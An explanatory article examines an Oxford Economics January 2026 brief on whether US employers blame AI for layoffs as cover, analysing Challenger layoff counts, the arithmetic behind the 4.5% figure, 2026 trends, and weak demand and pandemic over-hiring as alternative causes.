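# The Oxford Economics Finding That Firms Use AI as Cover for Layoffs (January 2026)

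## What Oxford Economics published in January 2026

Oxford Economics is a British firm that sells economic forecasts and advice. On 7 January 2026 it published a research briefing, *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), which found little evidence that artificial intelligence had begun to put people out of work on a large scale. US employers had attributed only a small share of their 2025 layoffs to AI. Oxford Economics suspected that even this share was overstated, because a company looks better to investors when it blames layoffs on new technology than when it admits to weak sales or to having hired too many people. Journalists call this practice AI-washing.

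Oxford Economics began in 1981 as a commercial venture with Oxford University's business college and now has more than 450 economists and analysts, according to its *About us* page. Governments, central banks, financial institutions and companies in fields from manufacturing to real estate use its research. The team that forecasts whole economies wrote the brief. Ben May, the firm's director of global macro research, spoke to the press about it, including in NewsNation's *AI isn't behind most layoffs*.

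Clients come to Oxford Economics for projections of growth, productivity and unemployment, and the firm did not think AI required it to change them. The conclusion in TechRadar's *Could AI be a scapegoat in layoffs?* includes the line "We don't yet see any compelling evidence to make substantial upward adjustment," which refers to near-term forecasts of productivity and unemployment. That is a high bar, because a few thousand lost jobs in one trade can be real without changing a national forecast.

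### The argument, and where each part of it comes from

The firm's website has a public summary of one short paragraph and four bullet points. Readers must fill in a form to download the full text, and most people who know its details learned them from journalists. ITPro's *Businesses aren't laying off staff because of AI* has the longest quotations, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI's Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared* explains the reasoning most fully. The argument has four steps.

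1. Employers cite AI for few of their job cuts. The summary has this only in general terms; the figure of 4.5% of the cuts that US employers announced in the first eleven months of 2025 comes from the full text, by way of the press.
2. Some of those citations are suspect, since blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than blaming weak demand or over-hiring (hiring in 2020 to 2022 beyond what later demand could support). This step comes from the full text alone.
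3. If AI were replacing workers at scale, labour productivity, meaning output per hour worked, should be growing faster, and in general it is not. The summary includes this.
4. Unemployment among recent graduates has risen, but soft job markets and a growing supply of graduates can explain the rise. The summary includes this too, and the press accounts add that Oxford Economics thought the rise cyclical (the kind that comes and goes with the economy's ups and downs) and not structural (the kind that lasts because the economy itself has changed).

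In its public summary of the brief, Oxford Economics says that more employers are "pinning job losses on AI" and that they cite other causes far more often. The summary does not include the claim that made the brief famous, that companies use AI as cover for layoffs.

The argument also uses employers' own explanations for layoffs in a slightly awkward way. It first accepts them, to show that AI accounts for little, and then doubts them. These steps are consistent only if employers exaggerate AI's role more often than they hide it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Oxford Economics did think the AI figure was more likely to be too high than too low. But a company that fears a dispute with its staff might have reason to call an AI layoff a "restructuring", which would make the figure too low. This problem doesn't affect the productivity and graduate arguments, because neither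 depends on what employers announce.

Oxford Economics also gave reasons to expect slow change. Surveys suggested that AI use had levelled off or even fallen at large US firms, where it would expect displacement first. Time saved on one task doesn't become a saving for the whole firm until managers reorganise the other stages of the work, which has historically taken years. One use of AI can also offset another. If AI helps jobseekers send more applications while helping employers screen them faster, the result may simply be more unsuitable applications.

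### What the brief hedged, and what the headlines did with it

The brief is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Its summary begins with anecdotal evidence that jobs are already being lost in sectors vulnerable to automation. Oxford Economics denies that AI is replacing workers "on a significant scale" and forecasts that it will not push up unemployment rates "heavily" over "the next few years". It notes that productivity has not accelerated, but warns that this "could change quickly" if AI keeps developing fast and a wide range of firms adopt it. It acknowledges the risk of a sharper shock but leaves it out of its central forecast.

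Oxford Economics wrote that it suspects "some firms" are trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". The passages quoted in the press give a motive for doing so, but no estimate of how many firms do it. This is a reasonable suspicion from people who watch companies for a living, but calling it a finding overstates it.

The headlines dropped most of these qualifications. Lichtenberg (2026) covered the brief for the business magazine Fortune on the afternoon it came out, in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*. "Corporate fiction" was Fortune's phrase, though Fortune added that Oxford Economics "suggests" it. IBTimes UK attributed the phrase to the firm in *AI Layoffs Branded a 'Corporate Fiction' by Oxford Economics*, which also gets the brief's title wrong and gives two different figures for AI's share of job cuts in successive paragraphs. ITPro, whose article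 is otherwise careful, wrote in its headline that businesses "aren't laying off staff because of AI" and were using it as an excuse, omitting the qualifiers "some" and "suspect". LatestLY, reporting from Mumbai, narrowed the subject to technology companies and declared that AI had not driven their layoffs.

Other outlets were more careful. TechRadar phrased its headline as a question, and Workplace Insight's *Evidence of AI-driven job losses remains limited, says Oxford Economics report* matches the original closely. But the stronger version spread. By early February, Fortune (2026) was defining AI-washing as the "false attribution" of job cuts to AI and presenting the brief as support for the charge, based on the 4.5% figure and the sentence that begins "we suspect". The figure doesn't support the charge because it measures how often employers blame AI, which has no bearing on whether they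 are telling the truth.

### The American job market in 2025

Most of the evidence in the dispute comes from the United States, which had an unusual job market in 2025, with little hiring and few layoffs. Employers made 63.0 million hires, 1.5 million fewer than the year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). The survey's official estimate of layoffs and discharges, which covers workers who lost their jobs at the employer's initiative, rose by 1.2 million to 21.2 million. That was still only about 1.1% of employment in an average month, close to the lowest rates since the series began in December 2000. The hiring rate fell from 4.1% in early 2023 to 3.3% in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Effects of a "Low-Fire, Low-Hire" Economy on Workers* (2026). In February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment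 Situation* (2026) cut its estimate of job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, or about 15,000 a month. Unemployment rose from 4.0% in January 2025 to 4.4% in December.

Low hiring usually goes with high layoffs, because both are marks of a recession. The Cleveland Fed's *The "Low-Hire, Low-Fire" Labor Market* (2026) traces the unusual combination of low hiring and low layoffs to a decades-long decline in movement between jobs. An ageing population and rising levels of education account for perhaps half of that decline, and the rest is not well understood. The decline was visible by the mid-1990s, so generative AI cannot have started it, though it could have added to it recently. The pattern continued into 2026. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that the hires rate was still near its weakest since 2013 in the middle of the year, although net job growth had picked up.

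In a market like this, an effect of AI may not show up in layoff figures. A company that stops filling vacancies because software now drafts its reports has cut jobs without dismissing anybody. In December 2025, Jerome Powell, then chair of the US central bank, noted that companies were announcing big layoffs, or saying that they would not hire for a long time, and citing AI, yet claims for unemployment insurance had hardly moved (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference*, 2025). He found that "a little bit curious" and judged that AI was probably part of the story but "not a big part of the story yet".

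### Four ways AI can stand behind a job cut

Much of the disagreement over the brief comes from people using "AI layoff" to mean different things. If an insurer dismisses forty claims clerks and tells the press that AI is the reason, the insurer could mean at least four things.

The firm may have installed software that now does the forty clerks' work, reading claim forms and settling the simple ones. This is replacement, in which a firm cuts jobs because AI already does the work. Oxford Economics said this was not happening on a significant scale.

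An insurer might dismiss its clerks now because a vendor's demonstration went well and it expects the software, due next autumn, to do their work. This is an anticipatory cut, and if the software disappoints, the insurer will have to rehire or let claims pile up. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune that many layoff announcements turn out to be like this when you read past the headline. The companies expect AI to cover the work, and "they're just hoping". *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reported the same behaviour from a survey of executives.

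In a budget shift, the firm cuts jobs to free money for spending on AI, whether or not AI takes over the work. Our insurer might pay for an expensive new system for pricing policies by cutting claims clerks, leaving the rest to handle more files each with the same tools. Oxford Economics wrote in the full text that firms in the sectors with the easiest gains from AI have the most reason to experiment with it, and that the money may have to come from wages, but "this doesn't necessarily mean AI has replaced workers". Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, similarly told CBS News in spring 2026 that whether or not AI is replacing the jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles". The brief therefore allows that a clerk can lose a job because of AI through a budget shift, which conflicts with ITPro's headline.

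Last, the insurer may have doubled its claims department in 2021 and lost customers ever since. In that case, the layoffs are a relabelled cut: the insurer would have dismissed the forty clerks even without AI, and it mentions AI because that sounds better. In February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same distinction between layoffs that companies "would otherwise do" and "real displacement by AI" (reported in Rogelberg, 2026).

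"AI-washing" is a looser term than "relabelled cut". According to Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?*, it first meant claiming to use AI in a product that had little or none, and only later came to mean blaming AI for unpopular decisions. Even the newer sense covers two complaints. Built In quotes the research firm Forrester as saying that people confuse "financially driven layoffs" with AI-driven ones, which describes relabelling. Forrester adds that many of the companies concerned have no mature AI applications ready. That would be just as true of an anticipatory cut, where the company may be wrong about what AI will do but honest about why it let people go.

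Real cases will often be mixtures. An insurer with too many clerks and promising software on order may not know how many of the forty it would have kept without the software. The public tallies don't measure this. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that employers announce, some of which may never happen. It records a cut as AI-attributed when the employer gives AI as the reason, so the forty clerks would be counted the same way in all four versions of the story.

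## How the one-in-twenty figure was calculated

Oxford Economics calculated its figure of 4.5%, or about one in twenty, by dividing the job cuts that employers attributed to AI by all the job cuts they announced. Both numbers come from the monthly tally by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs.

The calculation is simple, but the result changes easily with the layoffs counted and the date it is done. Leaving out the cuts from the US government's cost-cutting drive gives 6%. Comparing the AI cuts with all layoffs in the country gives 0.3%. The original calculation would have given 1.8% if done in October 2025, three months before the brief came out, and 21% if done in December 2026.

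### How Challenger builds the count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas collects plans for job cuts from public statements and government filings, according to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives. In October 2025, it found nearly 450 plans covering 153,074 jobs, according to its *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). That is an average of about 340 jobs per plan, but some plans were much larger. Warehousing companies announced 47,878 cuts in October, up from 984 in September.

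CME Group (2026), the futures exchange operator, advises caution with Challenger's tally. Challenger doesn't separate cuts due next month from cuts due in several years, or dismissals from jobs eliminated when people leave voluntarily. Some of the cuts are early-retirement offers. Challenger doesn't count jobs cut in small batches over a long period, and it doesn't seasonally adjust the numbers.

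Challenger's count omits employers that don't announce their cuts, such as a firm that lets five people go every month without a press release or one that stops filling vacancies. These omissions are large, since Challenger's 2025 total of about 1.2 million equals less than 6% of the 21.2 million layoffs and discharges in the official estimate.

For each layoff plan it finds, somebody at Challenger has to choose a reason. In one July 2026 case, Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, cut the jobs of 12 nurses in utilisation review (checking whether a patient's treatment is necessary) after it adopted software from Datavant. The nurses' union said that the hospital was replacing people with AI, which would oblige it to meet union leaders under a new contract. The hospital's leaders called that description "misleading". According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July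 2026* (2026), the hospital hadn't made clear which product it was using, so Challenger filed the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". The firm uses this label when a company gives new technology as the main reason for a layoff and only alludes to AI.

So the reason in the table is a reader's judgement about what an employer said. That judgement hardly matters when the cut is 12 nurses, but when an employer plans to cut ten thousand jobs, it can determine the month's headline.

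Many employers give more than one reason for job cuts. The 2025 table in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) lists 28 reasons, and their figures add up to exactly 1,206,374, the total number of cuts. Each job is therefore counted under only one reason. If an employer mentions both weak sales and AI in the same announcement, Challenger has to pick one or divide the jobs between them. If it picks one, the table attributes all the cuts to that reason, which either overstates or understates AI's part in them.

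AI has been on the list only since 2023. Challenger counted 12,742 AI-attributed cuts in 2024, according to Eastern Mirror (2026), an Indian newspaper, and 54,836 in 2025. Subtracting both from the running total of 71,825 leaves 4,247 for 2023. AI-attributed cuts were 0.6% of all announced cuts in 2023, 1.7% in 2024 and 4.5% in 2025.

The "technological update" label complicates this upward trend. In the first half of 2025, Challenger attributed about 20,000 cuts to technological causes such as automation, and only 75 explicitly to AI. Andy Challenger told CFO Dive that companies were using the phrase "technological update" more than at any time in the past decade, and that it probably concealed AI cuts. The technological total was 20,219 at the end of July, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Summer Lull Ends* (2025), and was unchanged at the end of December. Over the same five months,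 the explicit AI total rose from 10,375 to 54,836.

Employers may have started doing something new in those months or just using a new word for what they already did. Adding the two categories allows for either possibility and gives 75,055 cuts, or 6.2% of the 2025 total. Getting a higher share for the year would require changing the denominator or assuming that employers hid AI behind some other reason.

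### Why 4.5% and not 4.7%

As Lichtenberg reported, the brief counted nearly 55,000 AI-attributed cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 and called them 4.5% of all reported job losses. Challenger's figures for those months are in its November report, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), and they give a slightly different answer:

54,694 ÷ 1,170,821 = 4.7%

The figures for the whole year do give 4.5%:

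54,836 ÷ 1,206,374 = 4.5%

But Challenger released the full-year figures on the morning of 8 January, one day after the Oxford Economics brief. The brief's percentage matched those figures but was wrong for the period the brief named.

Apart from the share, the brief's numbers are correct. It put cuts due to market and economic conditions at 245,000, and the November report has 245,086. It also said that over 75% of AI cuts since 2023 came in 2025, and 54,694 out of 71,683 is 76%.

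Challenger later corrected its November report, but that isn't the explanation, because the mistake was in the 2024 figure and didn't affect the 2025 total or the AI count. The firm had compared eleven months of 2025 with all twelve months of 2024, so it reported a 54% rise in job cuts when the true rise was 62%.

However, a similar mix-up at Oxford Economics would produce the 4.5%. If someone there wanted the latest twelve months and added December 2024, when employers announced 38,792 cuts, to the denominator, the total would be 1,209,613, and 54,694 is 4.5% of that. This is a guess, and a typing error would explain the figure equally well. The brief's argument doesn't depend on the difference of 0.2 percentage points. The figure soon became correct by accident, when NewsNation and Fortune both applied it to the full-year total of 1.2 million.

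### What to divide by

The denominator matters much more. In 2025 it contained something unusual, the work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's programme for shrinking the federal government. Challenger, Gray & Christmas put 293,753 cuts down to DOGE directly, meaning federal workers and contractors, and another 20,976 to its "downstream" effects on private and non-profit bodies that lost federal money. Together they were 26% of all the cuts announced that year. Without them the sum is:

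54,836 ÷ (1,206,374 − 293,753 − 20,976) = 6.1%

There is a good case for leaving out the DOGE cuts. People who ask whether AI is eliminating jobs usually want to know how employers behave when they are free to choose between staff and software, and the DOGE cuts were a political decision. Some weren't even final. In July 2025 Challenger noted that part of the federal total was still "in legal limbo" while courts decided whether it could go ahead. But Oxford Economics was asking how much of the year's job-cutting AI could explain, and federal jobs are part of that total. Either figure is fair if readers are told whether it includes the DOGE cuts, and AI's share is still small, at 6%, when they are left out.

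The 4.5% average also understates the share of AI-attributed cuts in tech and overstates it in most other industries. Of the roughly 55,000 cuts attributed to AI in 2025, about 51,000 were in tech, according to CBS News. Technology companies announced 154,445 cuts that year, so AI was the stated reason for about a third of them if CBS and Challenger define the industry the same way. In the rest of the economy, employers blamed AI for about 4,000 of more than a million cuts, or 0.4%.

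The brief also compared AI-related losses with all job losses in the United States. According to Lichtenberg's account, between 1.5 and 1.8 million American workers lose their jobs in a typical month, and Oxford Economics judged AI-related losses to be "still relatively limited" by comparison. The AI-attributed cuts from January to November 2025 averaged just under 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the monthly total.

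Of the available figures, the 0.3% makes AI's role look smallest, and it needs the most care because its numerator and denominator come from different kinds of data. The denominator is an estimate of everyone who lost a job, while the numerator includes only people whose employer publicly announced the layoffs and mentioned AI. No one has recorded a reason for the great majority of American layoffs, and the 0.3% figure counts all of these as unrelated to AI. That is probably right for most of them, since people often lose jobs because a building is finished or a restaurant shuts, but it is unlikely to be right for all. If a design studio lays off two of its six illustrators because clients now generate their own pictures, without announcing it publicly, the denominator rises by two and the numerator stays the same.

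Assuming that AI's share of unannounced layoffs is the same as its share of announced ones does not fix the figure either. That would mean nearly a million AI layoffs in 2025. Blame on AI came mostly from large technology companies, which also make many layoff announcements, so their habits are a poor guide to what happens in small firms in other industries.

### A few announcements make the total

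Challenger's counts change abruptly, which is unusual for an economic series that describes a gradual process. The table gives the counts from the start of 2025. Where the firm's monthly figures aren't at hand, it gives a total for several months, calculated by subtracting one running total from the next.

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 75 | 744,308 | 0.01% |
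| July 2025 | 10,300 | 62,075 | 17% |
| August–September 2025 | 7,000 | 140,043 | 5% |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% |
| January–March 2026 | 27,645 | 217,362 | 13% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June–July 2026 | 24,999 | 79,278 | 32% |
| August–September 2026 | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
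| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

Announcements by a limited number of large employers in October 2025 accounted for 57% of the year's AI-attributed cuts. Excluding October from both the AI-attributed cuts and the total cuts lowers the 2025 share, the brief's most quoted statistic, from 4.5% to 2.3%. This is why an economist with data up to September would have found a share of only 1.8%.

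The same table also supports a fair criticism from the other side, that the brief's full-year average accurately described 2025 but was a poor guide to where the count was heading. Employers attributed almost no job cuts to AI in the first half of the year, when DOGE cuts inflated the total, but they attributed 12% to it from July to December. Oxford Economics had almost all of these numbers in January and, as a forecasting firm, might have been expected to give more weight to the recent ones.

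But nobody could have been very confident at the time about which way the figures were heading. The last one published before the brief was 9%, for November, and the next, for December, was just 142 cuts nationwide.

### The count in 2026

AI's share of job cuts rose from 7% in January 2026 to about 40% in May, according to eWeek's *AI Is Now the Leading Reason Employers Cite for Layoffs* (2026). Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May, the most Challenger had recorded in one month. This brought the AI total for 2026 to 87,714, well above the total for all of 2025. AI was the reason employers gave most often from March to July. By the end of July, it accounted for 112,713 of 477,033 cuts, or 24%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

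Employers then blamed AI for far fewer cuts, under 9,000 in August, September and October together. In November the number jumped to 20,992, more than sixteen times October's, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Andy Challenger described AI as "back in a big way" and noted that insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing it alongside technology companies. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly figure on record, and Allstate, one of the largest insurers, cited AI as a factor.

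A single plan may also account for much of November's AI-attributed total. Procter & Gamble, a household goods company based in Cincinnati, Ohio, gave AI as one reason for a plan to cut between 20% and 30% of its product supply jobs by 2030, according to Human Resources Director. According to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, cuts in Ohio rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 in November 2026, and cuts in consumer products rose from 2,304 to 16,807. Challenger assigns a plan to the state of the company's headquarters unless the company names another place, so Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of both increases. If Challenger filed the whole plan under AI, the company could account for as much as three-quarters of the month's AI-attributed cuts, even though most of those jobs would still exist in 2027 and AI would be only one of the reasons for cutting them.

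For the first eleven months of 2026, the total is 142,393 AI-attributed cuts out of 692,510:

142,393 ÷ 692,510 = 21%

Set beside the 4.7% for the same months of 2025, this looks like a more than fourfold increase in AI's role. Part of it is arithmetic. Employers blamed AI for 160% more cuts than in the year before, but they also announced only half as many cuts for all other reasons, 550,117 against 1,116,127. Either change would have raised the share by itself. Had the other cuts stayed at their 2025 level, the sum would be:

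142,393 ÷ (142,393 + 1,116,127) = 11%

If the number of cuts attributed to AI had stayed the same while other cuts fell as they did, AI's share would have reached 9%. It reached 21% because the AI count also rose. The 21% figure therefore partly reflects the end of DOGE, not only how fast AI is spreading through layoffs.

DOGE explains only part of the rise in AI's share of cuts. Government bodies announced 92% fewer cuts than in the year before, which accounts for about half of the fall in cuts for reasons other than AI. The rest of the fall came from private employers, with retailers and warehousing companies each down 77%. If we exclude government from both years, and assume that no government body blamed AI, AI's share rises from 6.3% in 2025 to 21.3% in 2026. Excluding government raises the 2025 share but barely changes the 2026 one. If private employers' cuts for reasons other than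 AI had also stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would still be 15%. Employers therefore gave AI as a reason much more often in 2026 by each of these calculations.

The AI-attributed cuts of 2026 average about 12,900 a month, still less than 1% of the 1.5 to 1.8 million monthly job losses given in the brief. This percentage has the same defect as the 0.3% for 2025.

### Whether the count is too high or too low

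The calculation relies on the reasons employers give for layoffs. If an employer blames AI for a cut made for another reason, Challenger counts it as an AI cut and has no way of knowing otherwise. Challenger is aware of the problem, and observed in its July 2026 report that naming AI in a layoff announcement can win over investors.

Honest employers can also raise the count through cuts made in anticipation of AI, budget shifts, and announced cuts that they never carry out. The count includes all these jobs as AI-related cuts, even though AI hasn't replaced the people in them.

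The count can also be too low, because some companies avoid naming AI as a reason for layoffs. In the summer of 2025, when the explicit count for the year stood at 75, Andy Challenger told CFO Dive that some companies avoided the link because they "don't want press on it". Montefiore also had a contractual reason to be careful, since agreeing with the union's description would have triggered an obligation. Companies in that position can give a vaguer reason. In 2025 employers attributed 133,611 cuts to restructuring and 81,392 to cost-cutting, and gave no reason for another 21,918. Together with the cuts attributed to technological updates, that makes about 257,000, more than a fifth of the year's total, that could have had almost any cause. The count also misses vacancies left unfilled because of AI.

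If half of the cuts attributed to AI in 2025 were really made for other reasons, AI's true share would be 2.3%. But if AI was also the unstated cause of 11% of the 257,000 vaguely explained cuts, the two errors would cancel out and the share would return to 4.5%. Both assumptions are quite moderate, and Challenger's table contains no evidence for or against either.

The large monthly swings in the count don't show whether companies are telling the truth when they blame AI for layoffs. Large companies tend to announce many layoffs at once whatever the cause, so truthful announcements could produce swings this big, and so could a sudden fashion for blaming AI. The count plainly doesn't measure how much work AI can do, since it fell by 97% between May and October 2026 and AI's abilities did not.

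Separating the two errors would require knowing how many people each company would have kept if AI had not existed. Challenger's researchers rely on press releases, which don't include that number. The 21% is therefore no better evidence that AI has begun to replace people in large numbers than the 4.5% was that companies use AI as cover.

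## Weak demand and past over-hiring as the causes of the 2025 layoffs

In the brief, Oxford Economics named two possible causes of the layoffs that some employers may have wrongly blamed on AI: weak demand and "excessive hiring in the past". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East adds cyclical slowdowns and reports that these causes together explain most job losses. In its public summary, Oxford Economics claims only that employers cite such causes far more often than AI, and the reasons they cite may not be the real ones.

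US output grew at a decent pace in 2025, so weak demand can explain layoffs in some industries but not a general wave of them. Past over-hiring is a better explanation, though it fits the layoffs of 2023 better than those of 2025.

### How each cause leads to layoffs

Weak demand is the simplest case. A furniture maker whose orders fall by a tenth has a tenth less work. It can cut overtime and leave vacancies unfilled for a while, but if the orders don't come back, it will lay people off.

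Slow sales growth can have the same result. Suppose better tools and methods raise a firm's output per worker by 2% a year, while its sales grow by only 1%. For every 100 workers it had last year, it now needs 99. Most firms lose more people than that to resignations and retirement, so they don't have to dismiss anyone. But when few workers leave for other jobs, as in 2025, the firm is more likely to resort to layoffs.

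Over-hiring can lead to layoffs years later. A software company with 1,000 staff in 2020 might expect its sales to grow by 40% in three years and hire 400 more people. If sales grow by only 20%, the company has about 200 people too many, even though it is selling more than ever. It may delay layoffs because severance is expensive and growth might return. So over-hiring, unlike weak demand, can cause layoffs at companies with record profits.

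Interest rates affect both. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, held its main rate near zero from March 2020 to March 2022, then raised it above 5% by the middle of 2023. A higher rate makes distant profits worth less today. For $100 of profit that a project will earn in ten years, the sums at 1% and 5% interest are:

$100 ÷ 1.01¹⁰ = $91

$100 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ = $61

When interest rates are low, a company has more reason to pay engineers now for a product that will earn money much later, as technology companies often do. When rates rise, some of those projects are no longer worth the wages, even if the sales forecast hasn't changed. Higher rates also reduce demand for things people buy on credit, especially houses.

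The Federal Reserve cut interest rates at its last three meetings of 2025 to support the job market, according to KPMG's *A miserable year for workers* (2026), a note by the accounting firm's chief economist, Diane Swonk. Rates were still far above their 2021 level, which hurt housing. In June 2026, Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy expanded at solid 2.1% pace in January-March* that housing investment had fallen for five quarters in a row, a period that includes all of 2025. Yet construction companies announced fewer job cuts in 2025 than in 2024 (8,649 against 11,760), and so did real estate companies (2,107 against 4,712), according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026). If interest rates drove the layoffs announced in 2025, they did so mainly through earlier over-hiring rather than the housing market.

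### The reasons employers gave in 2025

The brief's evidence for its rival explanation was that employers blamed market and economic conditions for more than four times as many cuts as AI, as Lichtenberg reported. This is Challenger's ranking for the full year:

| Stated reason | Announced cuts, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE (the federal cost-cutting drive) | 293,753 | 24.4% |
| Market and economic conditions | 253,206 | 21.0% |
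| Closing of a store, unit or department | 191,480 | 15.9% |
| Restructuring | 133,611 | 11.1% |
| Cost-cutting | 81,392 | 6.7% |
| Artificial intelligence | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| Bankruptcy | 38,883 | 3.2% |
| Acquisition or merger | 25,622 | 2.1% |
| No reason given | 21,918 | 1.8% |
| DOGE, downstream effects | 20,976 | 1.7% |
| Technological update (possibly AI) | 20,219 | 1.7% |
| Loss of a contract | 16,797 | 1.4% |
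| Downturn in demand | 9,802 | 0.8% |
| Federal cuts or shutdown | 9,058 | 0.8% |
| Tariffs | 7,908 | 0.7% |
| End of the electric-vehicle tax credit | 7,648 | 0.6% |
| Financial loss | 7,524 | 0.6% |
| Relocation within the US | 4,847 | 0.4% |
| Ten smaller reasons | 6,894 | 0.6% |

The table supports the brief's modest claim that employers cited other reasons far more often than AI. ITPro went further and wrote that employers attributed most of the losses to economic conditions, but the share in the table is about a fifth.

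Like "AI", "economic conditions" is the employer's own explanation for layoffs. A chief executive may find it more comfortable to blame the economy than to admit to hiring too many people. Oxford Economics distrusted the AI figure because that explanation flatters the employer. The same doubt applies to "economic conditions", but less strongly, since investors don't reward a company for weak markets.

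About a third of the cuts have labels that describe what the employer did but not why. A retailer may close a shop because it lost customers, lost its lease, or moved the business online. Labels such as "restructuring" and "cost-cutting" are even vaguer.

On a generous count, weak demand accounts for 326,212 cuts, or 27% of the total. This includes every row that could reflect customers buying too little: market and economic conditions, downturns in demand, lost contracts, bankruptcies and financial losses. Adding all closings raises the share to 43%. It exceeds half, at 58%, only if we also exclude the DOGE cuts from the total. The row specifically for downturns in demand has fewer than a fifth as many cuts as the AI row.

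The table has no row for over-hiring. Companies that laid people off for this reason probably called it restructuring or cost-cutting, so the table can't show whether over-hiring caused many layoffs or few. Testing either part of the brief's explanation, weak demand or over-hiring, requires evidence from sources other than the employers making the cuts.

### Whether demand was weak

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, is the broadest check. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Estimates from early 2026 showed GDP shrinking at a rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025, then growing at 3.8% and 4.4% in the next two (Fox Business, *US economic growth revised lower in fourth quarter*). BEA (2026) put growth in the fourth quarter at 0.5%.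 In September 2026, the agency revised its figures back to 2021 (BEA, *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*). The new estimates put 2025 growth at 0.1% in the first quarter, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

Growth slowed from 2.8% in 2024 to an estimated 2.1% in 2025, according to Quartz, though the 2025 estimate predates the September revision. This was not a slump, and the two poor quarters look worse than they were. The government shut down for 43 days in the autumn, and federal spending and investment fell at a rate of 16.6% in the last quarter. Private demand kept growing, though more slowly by the end of the year. Sales to private buyers within the country, a measure that leaves out government, trade and inventories, grew at 2.9% in the third quarter and 1.8% in the fourth, according to ARY News' *US fourth-quarter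 GDP growth revised lower to a 0.5% rate*.

Profits fit the weak-demand explanation even less well. Corporate profits rose by 22.8% over the four quarters to the middle of 2026, according to the data company Haver Analytics, which would be unusual if companies couldn't find customers.

The job market, however, did look like one in a weak economy. Employers added hardly any jobs, and health care and social assistance more than accounted for the gains between May and December, according to KPMG. Swonk concluded that growth had "decoupled from the labor market". Payrolls therefore suggested weak demand even though output did not. Later revisions widened the gap. Until September 2026, official figures showed that personal income, excluding government benefits and adjusted for inflation, was still below its January 2025 level. The revised figures put it 1.6% above that level, according to Econbrowser's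 *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), a post on an economics blog. The economy thus looked weaker when Oxford Economics was writing than it now appears to have been.

Slow job growth can have causes other than weak demand. Tighter immigration policy reduces the number of available workers, and a company unsure about tariffs may postpone hiring even if its sales hold up.

The industries that announced cuts give a more detailed picture. In an ordinary downturn, one would expect carmakers, builders, manufacturers and hauliers to be among the first to suffer, because customers can put off buying a car or a machine. In 2025, the automotive, construction, industrial goods and transportation industries together announced 81,528 cuts, 26% fewer than in 2024. (Manufacturers did employ 68,000 fewer people by the end of the year, according to KPMG, so some of the decline evidently happened without large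 announcements.)

Outside DOGE, the increase came largely from retail, where announced cuts rose by 123%, and warehousing, where they rose by 317%. Together, the two industries announced 123,746 more cuts than in 2024, nearly as many as the entire increase outside DOGE. Weak demand plausibly explains at least part of this rise. KPMG describes large retailers freezing hiring because low- and middle-income households were short of money. But it also mentions the move to online shopping and plans to automate more work with AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas lists supply chains, changing consumer behaviour and automation among the warehouses' difficulties.

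Weak demand explains some of the cuts at businesses that depend on shoppers with little spare money, but it doesn't explain the technology industry's cuts well. Technology employers made nearly all the AI-attributed cuts of 2025, and Oxford Economics' suspicion that firms use AI as cover for layoffs matters most in that industry.

### Whether companies were still correcting their pandemic hiring

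Past over-hiring can lead to layoffs even when demand is strong, and some companies have come close to admitting this. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, announced 1,700 job cuts in January 2026 after a year in which sales rose by 16% and gross profit by 19%. *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026) reports that the company said it was acting "at a moment of strength" and that its finance chief spoke of removing inefficient layers. ASML profits from the AI boom and could easily have blamed AI instead. Chris Martin, a researcher at the jobs site Glassdoor, told Zillman that layoffs at healthy companies may be "a little bit of a hangover effect" from the earlier competition for staff.

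The timing also supports over-hiring as the cause of the first layoffs. US employers announced 321,970 cuts in 2021, the fewest since 1990. In 2022 they announced 76,284 in the third quarter and 154,329 in the fourth, then 270,416 in the first quarter of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, with one month of the fourth quarter left, so companies had little time to plan that quarter's layoffs around it.

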